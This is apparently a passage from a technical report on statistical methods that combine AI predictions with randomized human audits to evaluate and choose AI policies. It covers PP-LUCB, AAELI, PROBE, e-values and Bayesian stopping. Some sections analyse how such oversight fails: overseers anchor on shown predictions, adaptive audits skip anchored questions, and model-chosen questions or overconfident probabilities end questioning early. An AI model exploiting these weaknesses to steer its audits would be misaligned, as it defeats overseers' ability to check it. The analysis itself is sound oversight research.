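The intervals in the proof are very cautious. For the weighted differences, the interval after N evaluations of an option extends

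1.7 × √(V × (ln ln 2V + 0.72 ln(5.2/α)))/N

on either side, where V is N divided by the square of the minimum audit probability, and α is that interval's share of the permitted error. With two options, a δ of 0.05 and a minimum of 0.1, this is still about 1 after 2,000 evaluations, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The formula assumes the largest variance that the weighted differences could have, which is 100 here. In the example with 2,000 predictions, the actual variance was about 2.5.

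In the paper's most favourable result, PP-LUCB chose among three ways of assigning priorities to customer support tickets, with audits on 10% of evaluations, and picked the best one in all 40 runs. But each run had at most 200 evaluations, far too few for the intervals in the proof to separate the options. The result therefore shows that the corrected estimates favoured the best option, but not that the guarantee had taken effect. The judging model's prompt also included the ticket's true priority, which a model predicting an unknown human answer would not have.

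The experiment on human preferences went much worse. It used recorded verdicts from MT-Bench, in which people compared responses from pairs of language models. Six models competed, and a judging model predicted each verdict before an audit could reveal it. After 200 evaluations, PP-LUCB picked the model people most often preferred in only 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random guess. The figure rose from 20% when people checked 5% of the verdicts to 45% when they checked half. Ao and colleagues blame the small gaps between the best models, and say that people and the judge may have valued different qualities in a response.

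The guarantee applies only when a run meets the stopping condition. None of these runs did, so their poor results don't contradict it. They do show the danger of treating whichever option leads when the budget runs out as a certified winner.

PP-LUCB also works when overseers take hours or days to reply. The project can keep evaluating outputs while it waits, but it must widen the interval to account for the missing answers. The extra width on each side is the number of pending audits divided by the product of the minimum audit probability and the number of evaluations. With ten audits pending, a minimum probability of 0.1 and 2,000 evaluations, it is 0.05. This allowance covers the worst answers that could still arrive, so it works even if people take longer over questions where they disagree with the model. In tests with simulated delays, the median run needed at most three extra rounds,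 though the two options in those tests were very far apart.

### Correcting the bet

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extends the correction from averages to any test based on e-values. An e-value, such as the gambler's money, is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim being tested is true.

Let e(Y) be the number by which the gambler would multiply the money after seeing a human answer. The prediction-powered version multiplies it by

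e(F) if nobody audits the question, and

e(F) + (e(Y) − e(F))/π if an overseer does.

The average is again e(Y), so the game stays fair and the gambler can stop at any time. This gives the same result as betting on Z when the bet is on an average. It also provides a correction for other tests, such as checking whether a system's behaviour has changed, where there may be no simple average to correct.

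The multiplier must never become negative, so people can't be asked too rarely. If e always lies between a and b, the audit probability has to be at least 1 − a/b. Suppose a project uses the lead-of-four rule, has a model predict each overseer's answer to a single comparison, and asks only some of the overseers. In the original game, an answer for A multiplied the money by 7/3 and an answer for B by 3/7, so the audit probability must be at least 1 − (3/7)/(7/3), or about 82%. With an audit probability of 10%, an overseer who chose B after the model predicted A would multiply the money by −16.7, which makes no sense as a bet. To audit only 10% of the answers, the gambler has to bet much less, with multipliers of about 1.075 and 0.968, so each answer provides much less evidence.

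In two case studies by Csillag and colleagues, the correction prevented errors that came from treating predictions as true labels. In the first, a model used survey answers to predict who had diabetes, and researchers checked the true diagnosis for only 1% of people. The corrected interval for the diabetes rate contained the true value and was narrower than an interval from the checked cases alone. Treating the predictions as real diagnoses gave a very narrow interval around a wrong value. The second study tested whether a model that classifies forest cover had become unreliable, using true labels for about 0.5% of cases. The corrected test detected the problem much sooner than a test that used only those labels. A test that treated the predictions as true labels raised an alarm before the problem had begun.

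### Learning which answers to buy

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAELI, a method that estimates an average human answer with fewer audits. For every possible value of the average, a separate hypothetical gambler bets that the value is wrong. The values whose gamblers haven't reached 20 units of money form a 95% confidence sequence. The bets adapt to how much the data actually vary, so AAELI avoids the worst-case assumption behind PP-LUCB's intervals.

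AAELI also learns how to use the models' outputs. It starts by auditing questions at a constant rate until it has at least 30 human answers. It then trains a predictor on those answers, using the models' outputs and other features of each question, and keeps updating it. The predictor can learn to compensate if the models consistently overestimate how popular A is, and it can avoid counting the same information several times if some models nearly duplicate one another. Validity doesn't depend on the predictor being accurate, because the random audits correct its remaining errors.

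Audits are most useful on questions where the human answer is hardest to predict from what is already known. PP-LUCB targets large differences between people and the model, but some of these are predictable. If a model always gives 0.8 where people give 0.6, further audits add little information. AAELI therefore makes the audit probability proportional to the standard deviation of the human answer, given the information available beforehand. With two options, the standard deviation is 0.5 where people are evenly split and 0.3 where they split 90–10, so the evenly split questions should get about 1.7 times as many audits.

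In AAELI's simulations, auditing the questions on which the models were undecided worked only about as well as auditing at a constant rate. Auditing those on which the models disagreed with one another was clearly worse. The simulated models shared some errors, which disagreement can't reveal. AAELI's learned rule needed 10.4% fewer human answers than a constant rate to reach a narrow interval.

Gao and colleagues then made the judges worse in three tests. In the first, they biased all three judges upwards, enough to turn a prediction of 50% into 82%. In the second, they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. At that level, any number of judges would be worth about 1.2 independent votes. In the third, a hidden factor that influenced people's answers pushed all the judges the opposite way on about 8% of the questions. AAELI's confidence sequences remained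 valid in all three tests, and it needed fewer human answers than the competing methods.

These failures made votes from simulated annotators unreliable. A random audit can find a mistake that every model makes, and the mistake's weight in the estimate doesn't depend on how many models agreed.

On real data from Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 870 human answers to produce an interval 0.10 wide from end to end, roughly 21% fewer than the 1,100 or so needed by the best competing method. The interval estimated how often one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with people's preferences, which was about 62% of the time. The same mathematics would apply to the share of comparisons won by a policy, but the number of answers needed could be quite different. An ordinary interval of the same width would need about 360 human answers and no model. Most of the extra answers are needed to keep the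 interval valid when data collection can stop at any time.

### Conditions for a valid audit

All these methods replace assumptions about the model with assumptions about the audits. This is better because a project can control its audits but not a model's errors. The audits still have to meet several conditions.

The project must know and record the audit probability for every question. Suppose the overseers in the example with 2,000 predictions skip half the questions they receive. If the developer still divides by 0.1 when the real probability is 0.05, the correction will be −0.075 instead of −0.15. The estimate will then be 0.525, and A will appear to win. Dividing by 0.05 would fix this if the overseers skipped questions at random. If they skip the questions on which they would have chosen B, dividing by 0.05 isn't enough, because the chance of getting an answer depends on the answer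 itself.

Every kind of question also needs a minimum audit probability. Ao and colleagues recommend setting one within each segment, such as each language or level of risk, because the overall rate can look reasonable even when nobody checks one of the segments. Very small probabilities are valid but make the estimate vary more. With 2,000 questions and an audit probability of 0.01, a single disagreement moves the estimate by 0.05.

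The questions and people must come from the same population for as long as the project collects answers. If the questions change halfway through, the corrected average still describes the questions asked so far but may not describe the current ones. AAELI's real-data tests couldn't reveal this problem because every question came from a fixed collection.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to relax some of these conditions. The method replaces each missing answer with a set of plausible answers and uses existing calibration data to control how often the set leaves out the true one. It needs no new random audits, and some versions can handle populations that change over time.

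A method of this kind limits how precisely A's share can be estimated, however many questions the project collects. If the set contains both A and B on 20% of questions and misses the true answer on 5%, the interval for A's share must be at least 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 wide. The method could therefore identify the winner when one option is far ahead, but not when the two are close.

The people who perform the audits must also be representative of the overseers. Ao and colleagues treat each human score as the truth but acknowledge that real reviewers vary. Random variation between overseers does no harm if the developer wants their average preference and assigns each audit to a randomly chosen overseer. A preference shared by the reviewers but not by the other overseers would bias the result.

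### Why the overseer mustn't see the prediction

An audit measures the difference between the model's prediction and a person's answer. If the person sees the prediction first, anchoring pulls their answer toward it, so a correction based on the measured difference removes only part of the model's bias.

In the anchoring model used earlier for drafts, a person adopts the model's answer with probability a, so the measured average difference shrinks to 1 − a times its true size. In the example, the difference is −0.15 in a clean audit. If a is 0.4, it shrinks to −0.09, and the corrected estimate becomes 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51.

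| Probability of adopting the prediction | Mean difference found by audits | Corrected estimate | Fixed-time interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean answers) | −0.15 | 0.45 | ±0.069 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.48 | ±0.063 |
| 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.51 | ±0.055 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.54 | ±0.047 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | ±0.021 |

A takes the lead once a exceeds one third. The labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggested values of 0.5 to 0.6, so such a reversal is realistic. The interval also narrows as anchoring increases, because people appear to agree with the model more often. To a developer, the predictor would look better and the result more precise.

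The mathematics still works if Y stands for the answers people give after seeing the prediction. The average of Z equals the average of those answers, and the confidence sequence contains it with the stated probability. A δ-correct rule will then reliably find the option people favour just after seeing the prediction. With enough audits and an a of 0.4, it will select A, although the overseers prefer B when they haven't seen the prediction. Extra audits of the same kind can't correct the result, since they all measure the anchored preference.

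Adaptive audit rules could make the problem harder to notice. Both PP-LUCB and AAELI ask people fewer questions where earlier audits suggest there is little left to learn. Anchored answers look easy to predict, so these rules would send people fewer of the questions on which they rely most on the model.

As with drafts, a project can avoid this by recording each overseer's answer before revealing the model's. The form should also leave out the model's explanation and confidence, since either can suggest the answer. An overseer who asks their own chatbot for advice is no longer giving an independent answer, even if the project's form shows nothing from the model.

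## How many human answers does a good predictor save?

If a predictor's guesses have correlation ρ with the human answers, it can save at most a fraction ρ² of those answers. The limit is 25% for a correlation of 0.5, 49% for 0.7 and 81% for 0.9. Most language models that predict people's preferences have correlations closer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

### From correlation to savings

As before, let Y be an overseer's answer and F the model's prediction of it. Suppose the project knows the model's average prediction m, because it has already run the model on a very large number of similar questions. It can then replace each human answer with

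Y − β(F − m),

where β is a weight. Since F − m averages zero, the adjusted answer has the same average as Y for any β. The adjustment removes some of the luck in which questions the project happened to draw. If Y and F have standard deviations σ and τ, the variance of the adjusted answer is

σ² + β²τ² − 2βρστ.

This variance is smallest when β = ρσ/τ, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ². The number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so it is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − ρ².

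The number of human answers saved depends on β, the weight that the correction gives to the model's predictions. In the earlier example with 2,000 predictions and 200 audits, the model saved no human work because β was 1. The predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the human answers. With the best β, 0.54, about 147 human answers would have been as informative as 200 without the model.

The full saving also requires many predictions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the saving when the number of predictions is limited. If ρ² is 0.7, a study that would otherwise need 200 human answers needs 93 with 400 predictions, 65 with 2,000, and at least 60 however many are added.

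### Why agreement is a poor guide

A model that often agrees with people may still save no human answers. Suppose people prefer A in 90% of comparisons, and a model picks A at random 90% of the time. The two agree on 82% of comparisons and choose A equally often, but the model's picks don't help predict which comparisons A loses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that zero correlation is possible at any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

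When people and the model both split evenly between A and B, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. GPT-4 agrees with people about 78% of the time on Chatbot Arena, which would then give a correlation of 0.56 and save 31% of the human answers. Saving half would require 85% agreement, and saving 81% would require 95%. Those rates may be unattainable because people disagree with each other. If 80% of people side with the majority on every question, a model that always predicts the majority correctly agrees with individual answers 80% of the time and saves 36%.

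The correlation also has to hold within each option. Suppose people rate A's outputs 0.7 on average and B's 0.4, and a model scores every output from A 0.7 and every output from B 0.4. Its scores correlate with the ratings across the pooled data, but F − m is always zero within each option, so the adjustment changes nothing. Ma and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the average predictions ranked eight options in exactly the wrong order. The predictions still saved many answers when they tracked the variation within each option.

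When many overseers answer the same comparison, the model has to predict which of them will disagree with the majority. The digital twins described earlier had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the people they represented, which would save about 4% of the human answers.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a model's judgements only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and considers a model too poor to use if its ρ² is below 0.2. With an even split, these thresholds correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%.

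### When the correlation has to be learned

A project seldom knows ρ in advance, but it could estimate ρ from the human answers collected so far. Ma and colleagues show that putting this estimate into 1 − ρ² understates the remaining noise, so a project that stops when the resulting interval is narrow enough can stop too soon. If the estimates scatter evenly around ρ, their squares average more than ρ², so the calculated variance is too small on average. For example, if ρ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.93, the calculated variance is 0.135 instead of 0.19, and the project collects 29% too few answers.

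A deliberately low estimate of ρ would be safe, but it wastes human answers when the predictor is good. Lowering the estimate by 0.02 raises the estimated remaining variance by only 3% if ρ is 0.5, but triples it if ρ is 0.99.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, PROBE, estimates the remaining variance directly. For each option, it plots the human answers against F − m and fits a straight line. The height of the line at zero estimates the option's average, and the scatter around the line gives an estimate, v, of the remaining variance. After s answers, PROBE replaces v with the upper limit

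v / (1 − 2√(ln(1/η)/(s − 2))).

The true remaining variance is below this limit with probability at least 1 − η. With 200 answers and η = 0.01, the limit is 1.44 times v. The limit is equally reliable for any ρ, because the relative error of v has the same distribution for good and bad predictors.

PROBE starts with a calibration batch for every option and then works in rounds, halving its target precision ε each time. In each round, it collects new answers for every remaining option, with the number proportional to that option's upper limit divided by ε². It estimates each option's average from the new answers alone, drops any option more than ε behind the leader, and stops when one option is left. The upper limits come from earlier batches, so a lucky run of answers in the current batch can't make that batch smaller.

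The algorithm is δ-correct. Up to constant factors, it needs 1 + κ times as many answers as a method that knows ρ, plus the calibration batches. The project chooses κ, and a smaller value requires more calibration. With two options and a δ of 0.05, calibration takes 372 answers per option if κ is 1 and about 36,900 if κ is 0.1. In simulations with eight options, predictions saved answers overall only once ρ reached about 0.4.

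The proof assumes that human answers and predictions are jointly normal, with a known variance of 1, and that m is known exactly. A choice between A and B isn't normally distributed, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover comparisons. The model can be biased, but m must equal its true average prediction during the study. If an update to the model raises its average prediction by 0.05 and β is 0.7, the estimate for that option will be off by 0.035 no matter how many people answer.

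Ma and colleagues also tested PROBE on a simulation built from real car-loan applications, in which a lender had to find the more profitable of two pricing rules. The reward was the lender's margin if the applicant accepted the offer and zero otherwise. In the table, the expected saving is the average of ρ² for the two rules.

| Predictor | Correlation for each rule | Expected saving | Observed saving |
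|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples in its prompt | 0.28, 0.01 | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with examples in its prompt | 0.26, 0.33 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on past applications | 0.73, 0.71 | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| TabPFN | 0.82, 0.76 | 62.7% | 61.4% |

The observed savings closely match the formula, and every version picked the better rule in all 3,000 runs, even though the rewards were not normally distributed. But the largest saving came from TabPFN, a predictor for tables of data, not a language model. The fine-tuned model learned from 50,000 past applications, and few projects have that many answers from their overseers.

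The savings are also measured against a very cautious baseline. PROBE needed about 105,200 loan offers without predictions and still needed 40,600 with TabPFN. PROBE's batch sizes imply that it stopped in the third round, so the rules must have differed by more than about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the lender had known this in advance, it could have used a fixed sample of about 700 offers and picked the better rule 95% of the time.

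### A limit for judges of strong systems

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than a share ρ² of the human labels when the human scores and the model's verdicts are both yes-or-no and the labelled questions are chosen at random. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the model's verdicts match the human scores at least half the time, but no more often than the system it is judging succeeds.

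This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also right on 900. At best, the judge flags all 100 of the system's errors and another 100 answers that are correct. Only half of the flagged answers are wrong, and ρ² is 0.44. As both success rates approach 100%, the possible saving approaches one half.

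A better judge raises the limit on savings, to 75% if it makes half as many mistakes as the system. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no verdicts on general-knowledge questions, the possible saving exceeded one half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. For GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot comparisons, the possible saving came close to one half for some systems but never reached it. These models are now old, but the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so it applies again whenever an older model judges a stronger new one.

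The limit of one half often doesn't apply to close comparisons, because a system's success rate in a comparison is its win rate. If A wins 55% of comparisons and the model agrees with people on 78%, the condition for the limit fails. This doesn't make the model more useful, since ρ² is still only about 0.31.

The larger savings in the loan experiment are consistent with these results, since the reward was an amount of money and the best predictors had a ρ² above one half. Dorner and colleagues name specialised evaluators with plentiful training data as one way around their limit. Another way is to choose which questions to audit, which explains the halved costs in PP-LUCB's simulations.

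### When the predictions are worth paying for

Predictions also cost money, and in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which using a model costs less than asking people about randomly chosen questions. They study right and wrong answers, but the same mathematics applies to comparisons.

Their method uses human answers to estimate two rates. The model picks A with probability s when the person prefers A, and with probability α when the person prefers B. If the model picks A on a share q of all questions, the share that people would give A is

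θ = (q − α)/(s − α).

Let r be the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a human answer. The model lowers the total cost if

(√H + √(rM))² < θ(1 − θ),

where

H = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)² and

M = q(1 − q)/(s − α)².

H measures the uncertainty from estimating the model's error rates, and M measures the uncertainty from using a limited number of predictions. The right-hand side is the variance of a single human answer.

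Suppose people prefer A in 55% of comparisons and the model is right 90% of the time whichever option they prefer. Then s is 0.9, α is 0.1 and q is 0.54, so H is 0.141 and M is 0.388. If a prediction costs $0.01 and a human answer costs $0.20, r is 0.05. The left-hand side is then 0.265 and the right-hand side is 0.2475, so using the model costs about 7% more than random auditing. The model saves money once a human answer costs more than about $0.26, and at $1 it saves 23%.

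The same model would lower costs under the unbiased correction used in prediction-powered inference. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that this correction saves money if the mean squared difference between predictions and human answers is less than 1/(1 + r) times the variance of the human answers. Here the mean squared difference is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.236. The best audit probability is about 18%, and the total cost is 35% lower than with random auditing.

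The two methods differ because Choi and colleagues use the human answers only to measure the model's errors, while the unbiased correction also uses them as direct evidence about people's preferences. When the model errs equally often in both directions, Choi and colleagues' method needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many human answers as random auditing, so it saves human answers only if ρ² exceeds one half. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive general conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than corrections based on error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge beats human-only evaluation only for some combinations of error rates and true scores.

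Choi and colleagues' condition rarely held in their experiments. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and system. Even with free predictions, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than random auditing, and none did on a second exam that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy but would have needed four times as many human labels as random auditing. The largest saving was 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Real savings would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure both error rates.

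### Dividing human answers among questions

A model may predict people well on some questions and badly on others. The total error is then smallest if the project collects human answers to each question in proportion to the square root of that question's remaining variance. PP-LUCB's audits follow a similar square-root rule.

Kim gives an example with two equally large groups of questions, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. With 1,000 predictions and the best division between groups, 94 human answers (33 from the first group and 61 from the second) match the precision of 200 without a model. Auditing both groups at the same rate would take 101 answers, and a poor division would take 195, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second. Across Kim's examples, the best division needs at most 12.9% fewer human answers than equal rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that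 if the model is unreliable enough on some questions, people should answer all of those.

The remaining variances are usually unknown at the start. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate them while collecting answers. Their policy collects the next human answer for the question where it could reduce the total error most, and favours questions with few answers so far because their estimates are less certain. They tested it on 68 survey tasks with answers from people and their digital twins. On 38% of the tasks, the twins' answers didn't reduce the variance at all. Dividing the human answers equally made the total squared error 10–12% higher than under the best possible division, and their policy cut this excess to 2–6%.

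Ye and colleagues' rule minimises the total error of the estimates, but a project that has to name a winner on each question must also consider how close the options are. If two questions have the same remaining variance, but people split 80–20 on one and 55–45 on the other, the closer question needs about 36 times as many answers to identify the winner with the same confidence. The rule would give both questions the same number of answers unless the project marks the closer one as more important.

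## What changes when the model chooses the questions?

A language model can choose every question without weakening an anytime-valid stopping rule, because such a rule lets the next question depend on everything seen so far. Stopping rules can still fail if their other assumptions are wrong. The lead-of-four rule assumes a known accuracy, which may not hold on the questions a model prefers. A Bayesian rule may also take its assumptions about how people answer from the model itself.

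### When the choice does no harm

Suppose a project applies the lead-of-four rule to ten separate comparisons, and a model decides after each answer which comparison to ask about next. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.3, the chance that the wrong option in a given comparison ever gets four ahead is still at most 3.4%. This limit holds for any order of questions, even if someone designed the model to mislead, because the model chooses each question before it is answered and the choice can't affect the answer.

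This promise covers each comparison separately. To have all ten results right with probability 95%, the project can allow each comparison a 0.5% chance of error, which requires a lead of seven. The project needs the higher lead because it makes ten claims at once, whoever chooses the questions.

Some results hold only if the questions are fixed in advance. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* derives a normal distribution for its estimates by assuming that the comparisons don't depend on the answers. That distribution changes when earlier answers determine later questions, so the paper bases its stopping rule on a posterior instead. The model's choice is also limited when the questions count towards one overall average, or when it selects which of its own predictions people check, because the answers then need weights based on known selection probabilities.

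### Close calls

A model that selects informative questions will often pick ones where the options are nearly tied, because predictable answers add little information. If people name the right option only 55% of the time on these questions, the lead-of-four rule errs on about 31% of them. The rule also collects more answers on these questions, which could be mistaken for extra care.

A pilot study may not reveal the problem. In an earlier example, accuracy was 0.85 on half the questions and 0.55 on the other half. A pilot with random questions would correctly find an average of 0.7, and the rule would err on 15.5% of random questions. If a model then takes nine questions in ten from the harder half, the error rises to

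0.9 × 30.9% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 27.8%,

although neither the people nor the questions have changed since the pilot.

The project could assume an accuracy of 0.55 from the start. The odds of a right answer are then only 1.22 to 1, so the rule needs a lead of 15, which takes an average of 136 answers on the hardest questions. A rule that assumes no particular accuracy also stays valid, but it too needs many answers on close questions.

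A project that wants the best of several options can't always avoid close comparisons, because it has to separate the best option from the second best. But it can decide that some mistakes don't matter. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* lets the user accept any option whose value is at most 5% below the best, so questioning can end when two options are nearly tied.

### How a model picks an informative question

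A question can be hard to predict because the project knows little about the overseers, or because the overseers themselves are divided. Expected information gain is a standard score that separates the two. Let θ be what the project wants to learn and y the answer to a possible question. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The expected information gain is

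H(y) − average over θ of H(y given θ).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second how unpredictable it would still be if θ were already known. With even odds on A and B, the first term is one bit however accurate the answers are. At an accuracy of 0.7, the second term is 0.88 bits, so the gain is 0.12 bits. At 0.55, the gain is only 0.007 bits. A model with the right accuracies would therefore score the 0.7 question about 16 times as high as the 0.55 question, while a model that used only the first term would score them equally.

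*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) computes this score from a language model's own probabilities. The model writes a varied set of hypotheses, such as short descriptions of a person's taste in films. The method discards those that conflict with the answers so far and gives the rest equal probability. The model then proposes multiple-choice questions and supplies the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The method selects the question with the highest expected gain.

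The scores improve the choice of questions considerably. GPT-4o identified a celebrity within 20 questions 86% of the time with the full score, 64% with the first term alone, and 45% when the researchers simply prompted it for a good question. In a second test, 200 simulated users each answered five of the method's questions about their film preferences, and its recommendations then matched their tastes better than the alternatives' did.

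These tests don't show that the model's probabilities are good enough to use for deciding when to stop. Choudhury and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, and a language model gave all the answers. They also found that the questioning model's raw beliefs were overconfident, with most of the probability on a few hypotheses. In one case, GPT-4o mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male.

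Discarding conflicting hypotheses and evening out the rest corrects some of this, but the answer probabilities still come directly from the model. The method drops a hypothesis if it makes any one recorded answer too improbable, so a person who misreads a single question could eliminate the right description of their own preferences.

### How overconfidence ends questioning early

Suppose A and B start with even odds, and questioning ends when the posterior for one of them passes 95%. A model supplies the probability that a person's answer names the right option. If it supplies 0.9, one answer for A gives A a posterior of 90%, and a second raises it to

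0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81/0.82 = 98.8%.

The rule then stops at a lead of two and reports a 1.2% chance of error. If people are really right 70% of the time, the chance of error is 15.5%.

| Accuracy supplied by the model | Lead at which questioning stops | Reported error | Error if accuracy is 0.7 | Error if accuracy is 0.55 | Mean answers if accuracy is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 20.0 |
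| 0.7 | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 30.9% | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.5% | 7.3% | 35.4% | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.2% | 15.5% | 40.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 4.0% | 30% | 45% | 1 |

Underestimating people's accuracy wastes answers but keeps the error low when the true accuracy is 0.7. Overestimating it saves answers but breaks the guarantee, and readers can't detect the failure from the reported error. The problem is worse for close comparisons, where people's accuracy is furthest below the accuracy the model supplies.

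*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's answer probabilities to decide when to stop asking questions. Its robot puts groceries into a fridge the way the owner prefers. From two demonstrations, a language model writes candidate preferences, such as "fruit on the top shelf". For each candidate, a model simulates an owner with that preference and gives the probability that the owner would answer "yes" to each possible question. The robot asks the question with the highest expected gain and updates the candidates' probabilities. It stops once it has a plan whose expected shortfall across the candidates, measured as a share of the groceries placed, is at most 0.07.

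In 100 tests with simulated owners, the robot found the right preference 58 times and asked 2.15 questions on average. The best alternative was right 43 times and asked more questions. The robot settled on a wrong preference in its other 42 tests. In 11 of those, the right preference was missing from the five candidates, and in six the main cause was incorrect probabilities for the owner's answers. Mistakes by the model that played the owner accounted for another nine, so a real owner might have done better.

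Lowering the threshold to make the robot ask more questions didn't reliably help. On the most complicated preferences, too many questions reduced accuracy. In five of nine further scenarios with a physical robot, the robot asked nothing because some plan already satisfied the stopping condition. It had the preference wrong in two of those five.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. The limit is the number of candidates times the threshold, 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, plus allowances for imperfect planning and imperfect candidates. Even without these allowances, up to 35% of the groceries could be in the wrong place.

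The proof also assumes that the right candidate's probability never falls below its starting value of one fifth, because its predictions match the owner's answers. That is true if every answer probability is 0 or 1, but not in general. Suppose the owner says "yes", and the right candidate gave that answer a probability of 0.6 while the other four gave it 0.9. The right candidate made the correct prediction, yet its probability falls from 20% to

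(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 14.3%.

The limit then rises from 0.35 to 0.49.

### Is a Bayesian rule valid whenever it stops?

Some statisticians hold that Bayesian inference is valid under any stopping rule. A posterior depends on the answers received, and a decision to stop based only on those answers adds no information about the truth. *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) considers an analyst who collects data until the data reach a certain region, which will eventually happen whatever the truth is. Reaching the region is therefore not evidence, and the posterior stays the same, although the frequentist error rates change. The same reasoning applies when a model chooses the questions, provided that its choices use only the recorded questions and answers.

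The argument is correct, but it gives a weaker guarantee than δ-correctness. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that posterior odds stay calibrated at any stopping time, on average over the prior. If many projects stop at odds of 20 to 1, the favoured hypothesis will be right 20 times as often as it is wrong, provided that the truth varies between projects according to the prior and people answer according to the model.

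Suppose a language model gives A a 90% chance of being right before anyone answers, and each answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The stopping rule uses both numbers and ends questioning when either option's posterior probability passes 95%. If the first answer favors A, questioning stops immediately, whereas stopping on B requires seven more answers for B than for A.

| How often A is really right | Error when A is right | Error when B is right | Overall error |
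|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases, as the prior says | 0.2% | 42.8% | 4.4% |
| 50% of cases | 0.2% | 42.8% | 21.5% |

The Bayesian guarantee holds in the first row because the overall error is below 5%. A δ-correct rule would also have to keep the error below 5% in the cases where B is right. The Bayesian rule would give little protection to overseers whose preferences have low probability under the model's prior, even if that prior were accurate on average.

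de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show what happens when the prior is only a convenient default. They simulated tests of whether a fertiliser changes the height of wheat. Each test either used a fixed sample or stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1, with a limit of 25 observations. When they drew the fertiliser's true effect from the prior, the odds were accurate with and without early stopping. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly off with fixed samples. With early stopping they were much further off, and overstated the evidence.

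De Heide and Grünwald conclude that people can fully rely on the Bayesian argument only if their prior adequately represents their beliefs. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984) had already warned in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules* that a wrong prior does more damage when the data determine when to stop. A language model's probabilities are more like a convenient default prior than anyone's considered beliefs.

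*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* measures how much the guarantee weakens for a stopping rule that also chooses its questions. In its simulations, a person says how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the method ranks the options again and usually asks the person to compare the leader with its strongest untested rival. For every rival, it calculates the posterior probability that choosing the leader would lose more than 5%, and it stops when these probabilities total 10% or less.

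The loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of runs that stopped this way, just within the nominal 10%. That maximum came from the noisiest judgements, which were typically off by a factor of about 1.65. The recommended prior was set for larger errors, a factor of about 1.8. With a prior set for a factor of only 1.35, the rule stopped sooner, and the loss exceeded 5% in 17.1 to 17.7% of stopped runs with the same noisiest judgements.

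The rule learns about noise from inconsistencies between answers, but when questioning begins, the prior has twice the weight of the evidence from the answers. The paper describes its bound as "a posterior statement under the working model, not a model-free frequency guarantee". The bound also assumes every judgement is equally noisy, so it doesn't cover people who become less reliable on close comparisons or as they tire.

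Question order can also matter. Pilditch's rule for testing language models requires test items in random order, because it treats the first items as representative of the rest. If a model puts the easiest items first, the estimated range for the score can narrow around a value that is too high, and the rule will stop the test before it reaches the hard items.

### Options that nobody asks about

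Suppose a project has three policies, A, B and C, and the model asks only about A and B. The lead-of-four rule finds the better of those two with an error rate of 3.3%. If the project announces A as the best of all three, the guarantee does not cover that claim, because the answers would be the same whether C was better or worse than both. Requiring a larger lead cannot fix this, because every extra answer would also be about A and B.

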